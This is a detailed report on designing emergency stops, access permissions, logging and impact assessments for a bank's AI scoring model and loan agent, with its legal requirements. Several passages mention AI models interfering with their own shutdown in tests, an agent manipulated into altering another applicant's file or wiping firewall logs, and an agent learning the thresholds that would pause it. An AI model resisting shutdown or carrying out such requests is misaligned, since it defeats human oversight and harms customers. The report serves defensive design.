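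The bank's two systems have different safe states. The scoring model is in its safe state when no new scores appear, recent scores carry a warning and loan officers decide from the documents. The agent is harder to stop safely because applicants keep writing to it. Someone whose mortgage offer expires on Friday is harmed as much by getting no reply as by getting a wrong one, so the agent's safe state includes a person who reads its mailbox.

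An emergency stop can also leave an action half finished. Suppose an applicant sends a new payslip and the agent updates the employer, then the income, then marks the file as complete. A category 0 stop after the first step leaves the new employer next to the old income, and the scoring model may read the record in that state. The usual remedy is what TS 8200 calls an atomic operation, which the system performs either completely or not at all. The bank's database can treat the three changes as one, so that an interruption cancels them all.

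An agent can't take back an email once it is sent, so it should change the record first and write to the applicant last. A stop between the two steps then leaves a correct record with no message, which is easier to repair than a message about a change that never happened. Restarting can also cause errors. In one of the designs that Khan tested, resuming a paused run repeated an action from before the pause. If every action carries a unique number, the receiving system can reject the duplicate.

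Reaching a safe state does not repair the harm already done. Perez describes a hypothetical agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and their capacity takes days to return.

### How many actions get through

The number of records the bank has to repair depends on the rate at which the agent works and on three delays. Let r be the agent's actions per minute. Let d be the minutes until someone detects the fault, h the minutes until someone decides to stop the agent, and p the minutes until the stop takes effect. Let q be the queued actions that the stop fails to cancel. Then:

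actions after the fault begins = r × (d + h + p) + q

Suppose the agent takes 30 actions a minute, detection takes four minutes and the decision takes three. In the first case, the bank issues no new credentials to the agent and waits for the current one to expire after 15 minutes, while another program works through 20 queued actions. In the second, an operator closes a gateway, which takes effect in six seconds and cancels the queue. The third case adds an automatic rule that detects the fault in 30 seconds and closes the gateway without human approval.

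| How the bank stops the agent | Calculation | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for a 15-minute credential to expire | 30 × (4 + 3 + 15) + 20 | 680 |
| Closes the gateway by hand | 30 × (4 + 3 + 0.1) + 0 | 213 |
| Closes the gateway automatically | 30 × (0.5 + 0 + 0.1) + 0 | 18 |

If an employee needs two minutes to check one action, the first case takes nearly 23 hours of work, the second about seven hours and the third 36 minutes.

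The gateway prevents 467 actions, 447 of them by acting sooner and 20 by cancelling the queue. Once the bank has the gateway, a faster button would prevent almost no further actions, because 210 of the remaining 213 happen before anyone presses it. Further money should therefore go into detection and into agreeing in advance who decides whether to press the button.

The formula uses the worst case for the credential, fifteen minutes, which assumes that the agent renewed it just before the decision. If the decision came at a random moment, the average wait would be half as long, which gives 455 actions. The formula also assumes a constant rate, although an agent caught in a loop may speed up. It counts correct actions along with wrong ones, which is reasonable for planning because the bank will not know which were wrong until someone has checked.

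### Why the stop path must be independent of the AI

A stop path is everything between the operator's button and the point where the agent stops acting. If the path includes the agent or the machine it runs on, the stop may fail when it is needed, as it did when Summer Yue messaged her agent to stop deleting her email.

In the worst case, which TS 8200 calls an out-of-control state, the AI system cannot receive or carry out control instructions, for instance because communication has broken down. The specification treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI's work and one that controls it, but one of its conditions for controllability is still that the AI system can accept and execute instructions. An out-of-control system cannot do this, so the bank needs at least one stop that acts on something other than the AI system, such as the gateway, the database or the system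 that issues credentials.

Process plants have worked this way for decades. A refinery's safety system has its own sensors, logic and shutdown valves, separate from the controls that run the process day to day. Perez notes that in a common design, a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state. The bank could imitate this by giving the agent credentials that expire unless a monitoring program keeps renewing them, an approach that Zhu and Wang also mention. If the monitor fails, the agent loses its access within minutes. However, a harmless network fault will sometimes stop the agent too.

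Separate equipment still needs protection against attackers. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and according to Perez it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

An AI agent could in principle be the attacker. In controlled tests that Perez reviews, some models interfered with their own shutdown, but the situations were artificial and provide little evidence of how common this would be in ordinary use. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes while researchers still do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

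The bank's engineers can run a simple, useful test by listing every component between the button and the database, then checking whether the agent's account can change any of them and whether any share a machine with the agent. The list should include other programs that would act on the agent's request, because an agent that cannot reconfigure the gateway directly could still do so by asking a maintenance script.

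### Checking, rehearsing and reversing a stop

A screen that reads "stopped" may mean only that the agent's program has received the command. Zhu and Wang propose a stricter check, in which every permission the agent holds belongs to a numbered period and a stop ends that period. After that, no one can issue permissions under the old number, and each receiving system, such as the database or the mail server, blocks requests that carry it. Each system then reports what it had accepted before it began blocking. Finally, the messages that one system sent must match those that another received, because two systems can both report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them.

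The result is "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell". Without evidence of a stop, the result never becomes "stopped", however much time passes. In Zhu and Wang's tests, late actions got through in the three runs that lacked the barriers, and the barriers blocked them in the other four, which included a restart. The tests were small and used no real outside providers. The method also cannot confirm a stop at a company that offers no way to check, so the bank's answer for the letters at the mailing company would be "cannot tell" until someone telephones.

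Even without such a protocol, an operator can check within minutes whether the agent has stopped, without relying on a report from the agent. The database's own log will show whether the agent's account has stopped making changes. The system should refuse a harmless request made with the agent's old credential, and the queue should be empty.

Rehearsal tests the people as well as the software. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training operators on likely and severe events, including faults the plan doesn't cover. The bank could stop a test copy every month and the live agent a few times a year, at a quiet hour, and time each stage. The results would replace the guesses for d, h and p with measurements. Some rehearsals should take place while the usual operator is on holiday.

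Perez describes a case that suggests how much familiarity matters, even with the simplest stop. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. The button was there both times, but two incidents prove little about the campaign's effect.

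Restarting needs its own procedure. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to test a model extensively and then formally decide whether to return it to service, ideally with outsiders involved. They also advise developers to include exceptions in contracts that guarantee minimum uptime, so that they aren't pressured to restore a dangerous model to avoid penalties. Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026 ended in stages. The company trained a classifier, a model that screens requests, to block the known way around its safeguards, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

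The bank's agent could return in the same gradual way, first only reading records, then making changes that a loan officer approves, and finally working at full speed. It should receive new credentials, so that any forgotten copy of the old ones stays useless. Nvidia's OpenShell, a program for running agents in isolation, issues new credentials automatically at every restart, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. Before any of that, someone has to review the work that the stop interrupted. If the gateway held the 20 queued actions instead of deleting them, a restart would carry them out, even though they came from an agent that was already faulty.

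## Who should have access to the controls, and how are others kept out?

The bank should not grant the rights to stop and restart its AI agent on the same terms, because a mistaken stop delays some loan applications, but a mistaken restart lets a faulty agent resume work on customers' records. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the permissions. Four key holders (two operators and two system administrators) may stop and restart the AI systems.

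| Who | View status | Pause | Stop | Restart | Change settings | Read logs and other records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Loan officers | Only whether it is running | No | No | No | No | No |
| Operators | Yes | Yes | Yes | With a second key holder | No | Activity logs |
| System administrators | Yes | Yes | Yes | With a second key holder | Propose and carry out | Activity logs |
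| Change approvers | Yes | No | No | No | Approve or refuse | History of changes |
| Monitoring program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Activity logs |
| Risk and compliance staff | Yes | No | No | No | No | All, and they write the impact assessment |
| Auditors | Yes | No | No | No | No | All |
| The provider's engineers | During an approved visit | No | No | No | Propose, during a visit | Logs of the fault they are repairing |

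The agent's row covers only the administrative interface. The agent still reads loan applications, and it can pass a difficult case to a loan officer instead of finishing it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote, recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people. But an agent that could view the settings could learn how many changes a minute trigger a pause.

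The monitoring program may stop the agent without human approval, because people react too slowly to some faults. It is not allowed to restart the agent, because it could then repeatedly stop and restart a faulty agent overnight before anyone noticed.

Deciding what loan officers may do is harder. They are the most likely to notice strange scores, and under traditional machine safety practice they would have a stop button within reach. But a bank with 200 loan officers would then have 200 more accounts that an attacker could use to halt lending. One compromise is a button that reports a problem to the operators and pauses the agent if three loan officers press it within ten minutes.

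### One person to stop, two to restart

Suppose that at any given moment the bank can reach each of its four key holders with probability 0.6, which allows for nights, holidays and silent phones. The chance of reaching nobody is 0.4⁴, and the chance of reaching exactly one person is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³. Then:

at least one reachable = 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97.4%

at least two reachable = 1 − 0.4⁴ − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³ = 82.1%

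Suppose also that an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each account in a given year. The same reasoning gives:

attacker controls at least one account = 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

attacker controls at least two accounts = 1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ = 0.06%

If a stop required two people, the bank would be unable to stop the agent immediately in about 18% of emergencies, compared with 2.6% if one person could do it. The agent would keep changing records during the delay. Requiring two people would make a malicious stop much less likely, but the bank would gain little because staff can reverse such a stop fairly quickly. A restart can wait, so the bank can require two people for it. If only one key holder answers at 3 a.m., the agent stays off until morning, and a thief with one stolen account cannot switch it back on.

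If a stop requires two key holders, the bank would do better to put one of the original four on call than to appoint more. If that person answers 95% of the time, the bank can reach at least one key holder 99.7% of the time and at least two 92% of the time. Without anyone on call, the bank would need seven key holders to have a 98% chance of reaching two, and an attacker's yearly chance of controlling two accounts would rise to 0.2%.

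NIST's catalogue of security controls supports this division. NIST describes two-person approval, or "dual authorization", as a protection against insiders, and tells organisations to consider the risks of requiring it where public safety depends on an immediate response. The catalogue also lists it as an option for changes to a system (control CM-5(4)).

The percentages assume that the four people and their accounts are independent of one another, which is often untrue. A staff party or a telephone network failure may make all four people unreachable at once. One convincing fake email can fool several colleagues, and an attacker who takes over the shared login service gains control of all four accounts. If the chance of such a takeover is 0.5% a year, an attacker's chance of controlling two accounts rises from 0.06% to about 0.56%. Protecting the login service would then help the bank far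 more than requiring a third person.

Two key holders may also conspire, so NIST suggests rotating the duty. The software should check that the two approvals come from different people as well as different accounts, because an operator with two accounts could otherwise approve their own restart. Counting two takeovers at any time in the same year makes the 0.06% too high, because the attacker needs both accounts at once. A bank that quickly discovers the first theft therefore faces a lower risk.

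### Least privilege, separation of duties and the logs

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. NIST's control AC-6 applies this to both, so it covers the bank's agent and monitoring program. This limits both mistakes and attacks, because an operator without permission to change settings can't change one by accident, and someone who steals the operator's password can't change them either. The enhancements to AC-6 include logging every use of a privileged function, using a non-privileged account for ordinary work, and regularly reviewing permissions to remove any that aren't justified.

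Most of the work of restricting access is administrative. Someone has to find out which permissions each job requires, and the first set will probably be too narrow. An administrator who lacks one permission during a crisis will ask for broad temporary rights, which may last for years if nobody reviews them.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify which duties to split between different people and to set their permissions accordingly. One of its examples is that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit logs. Someone with both duties could create an account, misuse it and delete the evidence. This control takes time and staff. A small bank with two computer specialists cannot fill every role in the table, so it might have its parent company or an outside firm keep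 the logs.

AU-9 protects those logs. The basic control requires an organisation to prevent unauthorised people from reading, changing or deleting them, and to alert someone when it detects an attempt. Its enhancements describe several stronger measures:

- Write the logs to media that nobody can overwrite.
- Store them on a physically separate system, or on one with a different operating system, so that one flaw does not expose both.
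- Let only a few of the privileged users manage logging, and give others read-only access.
- Require two people to move or delete a log.

A separate log server would give the bank much of this protection if everyone in the table had no more than read access to it. The bank would need more storage and have another machine to maintain. Mistaken entries would stay in the log, so staff would have to correct them by adding new ones.

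The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the same idea to AI, recommending that agents have no write access to logs. At the bank, the gateway and the database would therefore record what the agent does. The guidance gives a fictional example of the danger. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks an agent that installs security updates to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

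### Logins, time limits and dedicated machines

Anyone who learns or guesses a password can act as its owner, as happened on McDonald's recruitment site. Strong authentication requires a second proof that is harder to steal. A physical security key suits key holders because it responds only to the genuine login page, so an attacker with a fake page gets nothing reusable. A code sent by text message is weaker, since an attacker can trick an employee into reading it out. People lose physical keys or leave them at home, so each key holder needs a spare. The bank can also show key holders the time of their last login, so that they will recognise one they didn't make, such as a login at 4 a.m. when they were asleep. NIST lists this inexpensive measure as AC-9.

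NIST's AC-7 protects against password guessing by requiring a limit on consecutive failed logins, followed by a lockout, a delay or another response. But someone who wants the agent to keep running could lock out all four key holders by entering wrong passwords for them. NIST notes that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because of this danger. One AC-7 enhancement lets a locked-out user log in with a different factor, which would suit the bank's stop screen.

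Under time-limited access, often called just-in-time access, an administrator gets special rights only when a task requires them, and the rights expire after a set period, such as two hours. A stolen account is therefore of little use most of the time, and nobody has to remember to remove permissions when a project ends. However, the administrator must request access before starting work and may have to wait for approval. The bank can accept that delay for a change of settings but not for an emergency stop, so key holders should always have the right to stop the system and obtain their other rights only when they need them.

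Revoking someone's access may not take effect immediately. NIST notes that after an administrator removes a person from a group, that person may keep their access until they next try to open the file or system. If the bank dismisses an administrator, it should therefore end that person's open sessions as well as close their account.

A dedicated administrator machine runs only the control screens. This prevents an attack in which an employee opens an infected attachment and the malicious program waits for that employee to log in to the controls. The separation tends to weaken over time. *SC-2*, a page by the security company UpGuard, describes how shortcuts slowly accumulate, such as administrators logging in to live servers from the machine they use for email.

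Each key holder needs a second laptop, which may be at home in an emergency. The bank could therefore give key holders a phone app that sends one command, "stop", to a small relay that accepts nothing else. A phone is easier to attack than a dedicated laptop, but an attacker who took over the app could only stop the agent.

### Network isolation and the CISA directive

Network isolation stops attackers from reaching the login page, where they could guess passwords or exploit a flaw. NIST's control SC-2 requires management functions to be separate from user functions but doesn't prescribe a method. According to myctrl.tools' *SC-2 Separation Of System And User Functionality*, which reproduces the text, organisations may use virtual machines or different computers, operating systems, processors or network addresses. The copy at Open Security Architecture adds that web pages for administrators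 may have their own login method and domain. An enhancement in Cloudaware's *SC-2(1) Separation of System and User Functionality* requires that management functions not appear on ordinary users' screens.

Two other NIST controls deal with the route to the interface. SC-7(15) routes all privileged network access through one dedicated entry point, where the bank can check and log it. SC-37 covers out-of-band channels, which are separate from those that carry ordinary traffic. They can be a second network, a direct connection to the machine or the post. For example, a new administrator's password should not be sent by email if an attacker may be reading the bank's email. The second key holder could confirm a restart by telephone, so that an attacker would need more than control of the bank's network to forge the approval. Separate channels cost money to maintain, and staff have to practise using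 them.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA made some of this compulsory for federal civilian agencies in June 2023. CISA's *BOD 23-02* covers management interfaces that administrators can reach over the public internet. Within 14 days of learning about one, an agency must do at least one of two things:

- Make the interface reachable only from an internal network, preferably an isolated one for management.
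- Put a separate checkpoint in front of the interface to control who gets through.

CISA prefers the checkpoint. The directive follows an approach called zero trust, which assumes that attackers may already be inside any network. An internal network alone is then weak protection, because an attacker could reach the controls from one infected laptop. A separate checkpoint also keeps working if the login page behind it has a flaw.

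Two weeks after the directive, Paganini (2023), in *Experts found hundreds of devices within federal networks having internet-exposed management interfaces*, reported on a study of more than 50 federal organisations by the scanning company Censys. The study found hundreds of devices with exposed management interfaces on roughly 1,300 machines accessible online. Paganini says these devices clearly broke the directive. Some agencies may still have been within their 14 days, but the number suggests that exposed controls were common even in organisations with security staff.

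The directive does not bind the bank, and even in a federal agency it would not cover most AI control pages. It applies to network equipment such as routers and firewalls, and excludes web applications and portals for managing cloud services. It does cover the small management controllers inside servers, which let an administrator work on a machine remotely even when its operating system has crashed. A bank that runs its own model could use such a controller as an independent way to stop the model by cutting the server's power, but it is dangerous to leave the controller reachable from the internet.

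EU rules already require the bank to have an isolated network, which needs its own equipment and maintenance. Key holders also need access from home, and the bank must secure that connection too.

### The physical shutoff

NIST's control PE-10, "Emergency Shutoff", concerns electrical power, mainly in data centres, server rooms and rooms with computer-controlled machinery. It requires an organisation to be able to cut the power to a system in an emergency. It also sets two conflicting requirements for the switches, that authorised staff can reach them easily and that they are protected from unauthorised use.

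A switch with a hinged cover, just inside the door of a locked server room, largely resolves the conflict. The lock keeps strangers out, the cover prevents accidental presses, and an authorised employee needs no password to use the switch. Anyone with a key to the room can still press it, so the bank must be careful about who holds one.

The same arrangement works on a screen. An operator who has already logged in to the control console should be able to stop the agent by holding a button down for two seconds, without entering a password again. The hold prevents an accidental click from stopping the agent, and the login already keeps out unauthorized people.

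### Identities for AI agents

The bank's agent needs its own identity, separate from that of any employee or other program. The bank can then restrict the agent, cancel its access without affecting anyone else, and recognise its actions in the logs. The most detailed official advice on this is the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It recommends that:

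- Each agent has its own cryptographic keys.
- The organisation keeps a register of its agents, compares it regularly with the agents that are running and refuses access to any that are missing from it.
- No agent can change its own permissions, or pass rights to another agent without an expiry time and a record of who granted them.
- A central service checks each request when it arrives, and privileged requests also need fresh proof of identity.

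The central check prevents an agent from relying on an old approval. In one of the guidance's fictional cases, an organisation gives a customer-support agent broad access at start-up and never checks that access again. An attacker who takes over a connected scheduling tool can then use the agent to reach account functions that should have needed a new check each time. At the bank, checking each request would slow the agent slightly but make revocation almost immediate.

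Even when an agent's identity is valid, someone with few access rights can misuse the agent's broader rights by getting it to act for them. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. For example, an applicant might write to the bank's agent and ask it to lower the income on a neighbour's application. The applicant has no access to that file, but the agent does. The bank can prevent this by giving the agent a credential for one application at a time, so that the database rejects a change to any other file even if the agent attempts it. This makes the system more complicated, because it has to issue and cancel many more credentials.

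The guidance suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a human approve as well when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents is probably weaker than it sounds, because two agents that run on the same model may fall for the same trick.

The guidance also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August 2026, after an incident with an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice to individuals. The bank's agent changes records that may affect someone's credit score, a task that is hard to describe as low-risk. A bank that followed the advice strictly would let the agent ask for missing documents but have staff change the records. This would save less labour, but there would be much less agent activity to stop in an emergency.

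NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations. One of these standards, OAuth, issues tokens that grant access to particular services. Another, SCIM, automates creating and removing accounts across many systems, which could help a bank cancel an agent's access everywhere at once.

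The paper is a consultation and sets no requirements. One of its open questions is how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The bank can partly manage this by giving the agent few permissions at first and adding others when staff see a need, as the joint guidance also recommends. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on next steps scheduled for 10 November.

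### Outside vendors

The software company that built the bank's system will sometimes need to repair it. NIST's AC-6(6) prohibits privileged access by people from outside the organisation, but contractors can count as insiders if the organisation gives them a status equivalent to that of employees. Under this rule, the bank would have to approve the company's engineers by name and hold them to the same rules as its staff.

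An engineer who wants access should name the fault, and a bank administrator should then open an individual account that expires after perhaps two hours. A password stolen a week later would then be useless, and the bank would avoid abandoned vendor accounts like the one that exposed McDonald's applicants. The engineer should connect through the same entry point as other administrators, and the bank should record the session. NIST advises organisations to consult lawyers before recording sessions, because the recordings can reveal personal information. The disadvantage of this arrangement is that a repair at night has to wait until someone at the bank wakes up and approves access.

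If the software company hosts the system, its administrators can do things that the bank's permission table does not govern, and the bank may not even have the right to stop its own AI. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, write that older software contracts typically don't grant this right, and that naming someone to stop a system achieves nothing without it. They recommend terms that grant it and also require the vendor to report incidents promptly and announce changes to the model. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, but a bank can easily read its own contracts to check whether it has this right. Whatever the contract says, the bank should keep one way to stop the system without the vendor's help, such as cancelling the system's access to the bank's own database.

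### When the identity service fails

Many organisations check every login through one identity service. If that service fails, the key holders cannot log in to the stop screen. The agent may still keep running, because it already has a credential that the database accepts without a further check. No one may be able to control the agent until that credential expires.

The bank's gateway should refuse the agent's requests whenever it cannot check them. NIST's SC-7(18) similarly requires that the failure of a firewall or gateway not leave a system insecure. People, however, need a way in that does not depend on the identity service.

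That way in is an emergency account that exists only on the gateway, so it works during an outage, after a lockout, or when an attacker has taken over the identity service and cancelled the key holders' accounts. The bank could keep its long random password in sealed envelopes in two safes. The account should only be able to stop the agent. Using it should alert colleagues, and the bank should change the password afterwards. NIST lists a comparable measure, an "audited override" of access controls, for threats to human life or to an organisation's critical functions.

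An emergency account bypasses most of the other protections, and several people share it. NIST warns that shared accounts reduce accountability, so whoever opens an envelope should sign and date it. Someone also has to test the account a few times a year, because a software update can stop the password from working, which is worse than having no password if the bank is relying on it.

Automatic clean-up can disable the account too. SIMP's *NIST 800-53 Rev4*, which reproduces an older edition of the catalogue, includes a rule that systems remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts after a set period. The rule makes sense for an account that someone creates during a crisis and then forgets, but the bank has to exempt the account in the envelope because it may go unused for years.

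The bank should not restart the agent during an outage, because the software cannot confirm that two different people approved the restart. Loan officers can do the agent's work for a day. For a longer outage, the bank could keep a second emergency password that does allow a restart, with half of it in each safe and no employee holding the keys to both.

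## What records must be kept, and where do impact assessments belong?

Anyone who stops the bank's agent will have to explain why to colleagues, and perhaps later to the financial supervisor. Suppose an administrator installs a new prompt at 13:55, and the agent starts entering monthly incomes in the field for annual ones, so that applicants appear to earn a twelfth of their real income. By the time an operator closes the gateway about seven minutes later, the agent has changed 213 records. The bank needs four records to work out what happened.

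| Record | Question it answers after the incident | What it shows here |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Did the bank foresee this harm, and what did it promise to do? | Wrong income data was a known risk, and the bank promised to correct errors within two working days |
| Activity log | What did the system do, and to whom? | 213 changes, with the old and new income for each applicant |
| Log of administrative access and changes | Who changed the system? | The new prompt, the administrator who installed it and the colleague who approved it |
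| Register of stops and restarts | When did the system stop, on whose order, and who let it back? | Gateway closed at 14:02, restart the next morning by two key holders |

A program writes the activity log, which may grow by thousands of lines a day, while people write the impact assessment and may change it twice a year. If the bank applies one deletion rule to all its records, it will either hold applicants' data for too long or lose the evidence of who changed the prompt.

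### What goes into the logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the deployer need for monitoring. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. Because credit scoring has no such minimum, the bank should find out what its software company decided to log before signing the contract.

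The appliedAI Institute suggests logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and any changes users make. CNIL asks whether the log includes the system's version, and whether someone could use the log to explain a particular decision. To explain a refused mortgage, the bank would need the model's input data, the score, the version and the loan officer's decision.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of this kind are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. At the bank, the log might show a low score at 10:14 and a refusal at 10:16, but not whether the loan officer opened the payslips. The bank could record that with almost no extra effort. But recording every click of 200 loan officers would be surveillance, and CNIL warns that logging should not come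 at the expense of the operators' privacy.

The log of administrative access and changes covers logins, new permissions, new versions, edited prompts and altered limits. Each entry needs the old value as well as the new one so that staff know, for example, what to change a limit back to.

The AI Act's record-keeping articles don't mention a register of stops, but without one the bank would find it hard to prove that its oversight works. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considers the real evidence of human oversight to be a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It points out that companies often offer an organisational chart instead. The bank's register should show when each fault began, when someone noticed it, when someone decided to act and when the agent stopped.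 It should also include rehearsals. If the register is empty after two years, either the system has run very well or staff have been afraid to stop it.

### The Article 27 assessment, step by step

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before a deployer first uses certain high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 27* page shows that the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers, such as banks, that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, even if they screen job applicants with a high-risk system.

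Suppose the software company redesigns the scoring model as version 5.0, and the bank plans to introduce it in January 2028. The assessment has six elements:

| Element | What the deployer describes | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The process in which it will use the system | Version 5.0 scores each application for a consumer loan or mortgage. A loan officer sees the score and decides. The agent collects documents and updates incomes and employers. |
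| (b) | How long and how often | From 10 January 2028, for two years. About 400 scores a week; the agent runs day and night. |
| (c) | Who is likely to be affected | Applicants, co-applicants and guarantors, especially seasonal workers and people with short credit histories. |
| (d) | The specific risks to those people | Scores may be too low for seasonal workers, who are rare in the provider's training data. The agent may misread a payslip and enter the wrong income. |
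| (e) | Human oversight | Loan officers check the documents and may decide against the score. Either of two operators can stop the agent alone. |
| (f) | What happens if the risks materialise | Staff check 20 changes an hour. If more than 2% in a day are wrong, the gateway closes automatically. The bank corrects the records within two working days and rescores the applicants. The complaints office answers within 15 days. |

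The fourth entry takes the most work. A useful entry names the affected group, the error and the reason to expect it, which is why the article requires deployers to take the provider's information into account. An entry such as "The system may produce biased results" would fit any system and gives an operator nothing to watch for. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that the potential effects of AI go beyond the 23 rights that the Act identifies, so a bank that checks only for privacy and discrimination may miss other effects.

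Elements (e) and (f) link the assessment to the stop control. To complete them honestly, compliance staff need to know which stop the bank has, who may use it and how long it takes. They need to ask the operators, because only the operators know the answers.

The incident with the monthly incomes also exposes a weakness in the bank's entry for (f). Staff who check 20 changes an hour will see two or three during a fault that lasts seven minutes, which is too few for a daily error rate to be much use. The bank would do better to compare each new income with the old one automatically and suspend the agent after several sudden drops. Under Article 27, the bank must then update the assessment, because one of its elements is out of date.

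The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, using a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must develop. For a bank, this authority is normally its financial supervisor. The authority doesn't have to approve the assessment or reply to it, and the article sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the plan. In similar cases, a deployer may reuse an earlier assessment or one by the provider, but a provider's assessment will not contain the bank's telephone numbers or its staffing at night.

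### Two related assessments

The bank probably already has a data protection impact assessment. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required one when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. One of its examples is the systematic, automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which describes most loan scoring. The organisation describes what it does with the data and why, considers whether this is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains after those measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts using the data, which Article 27 does not require.

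The two assessments overlap but address different questions. For data protection, the bank asks whether the agent needs to read an applicant's whole correspondence. For fundamental rights, it must also ask whether seasonal workers have a fair chance of a mortgage, even if the bank handles their data perfectly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets a deployer refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the new one, but the deployer still has to write the parts about oversight and complaints.

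ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, offers voluntary guidance on assessing any AI system. It covers benefits, foreseeable misuse, harm to individuals and effects on society, and explains when to repeat an assessment. Auditors cannot certify a company against it because it has no binding requirements. It would be most useful to the bank for systems outside Article 27, such as a chatbot that only explains opening hours and fees.

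### What the laws require

| Law | Who must assess | When | Filing and publication | How long to keep records | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployers that Article 27 names | Before first use, with updates | Results go to the authority (Art. 27); providers and public authorities register in an EU database (Art. 49) | Logs at least six months (Arts. 19 and 26(6)); provider's documents ten years (Art. 18) | Arts. 12, 18, 19, 26 and 27 apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027; Art. 49 is less clear |
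| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Nobody | Not applicable | Notices to consumers | Three years | Duties start on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays them |
| California privacy rules | Businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant privacy risk | Before new processing; by 31 December 2027 for older processing | Summary to the state privacy agency; full report on request | Five years, or as long as the processing lasts if that is longer | In force since 1 January 2026 |
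| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with "high-impact" AI | Before deployment, with updates | Public list of AI uses and summaries of waivers | No fixed period | In force; agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | Before launch and after changes in function or scope | Results appear online | General government rules | Compulsory since April 2020 |
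| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies that offer "high-impact" AI must make an effort to assess it | Before they offer it | None | The Act sets no period for documents on safety measures | In force since 22 January 2026 |

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required deployers to assess high-risk systems, but the state repealed that duty before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May 2026, after industry complaints and a lawsuit by xAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, criticises the loss of the assessments and of the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. But the new law is more specific about change records than the EU's. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a developer's records must include version identifiers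 and changelogs. A consumer who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for the system's name and version number, although lenders that already send equivalent federal notices may be able to rely on those.

California's rules come closest to making the result of an assessment matter. Their stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits (*California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*). A senior executive must certify the document. By 1 April 2028, businesses must send the privacy agency information about their 2026 and 2027 assessments, but not the assessments themselves (Skadden, 2025). They must also update an assessment at least every three years and within 45 days of a material change (Manatt, *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*). Much of a bank's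 loan data falls outside these rules because the state's privacy act exempts data that a federal financial privacy law covers.

The American memorandum also requires an agency to safely discontinue high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices, which include the assessment, unless the agency obtains a waiver. South Korea's law is the weakest of those that mention an assessment, because it only requires companies to make an effort to conduct one. It classifies loan screening as a high-impact use, and public bodies are supposed to prefer products that have undergone an assessment.

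The EU rules exempt systems on the market before December 2027 until their design changes significantly, so the bank could run its present scoring model for years without an Article 27 assessment. To rely on the exemption, it would need a change log that showed the design had not changed significantly. The July 2026 amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems but not Section 5, so the registration requirement in Article 49 has formally applied since August. However, the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it is hard to see what most providers would have to register until those rules apply.

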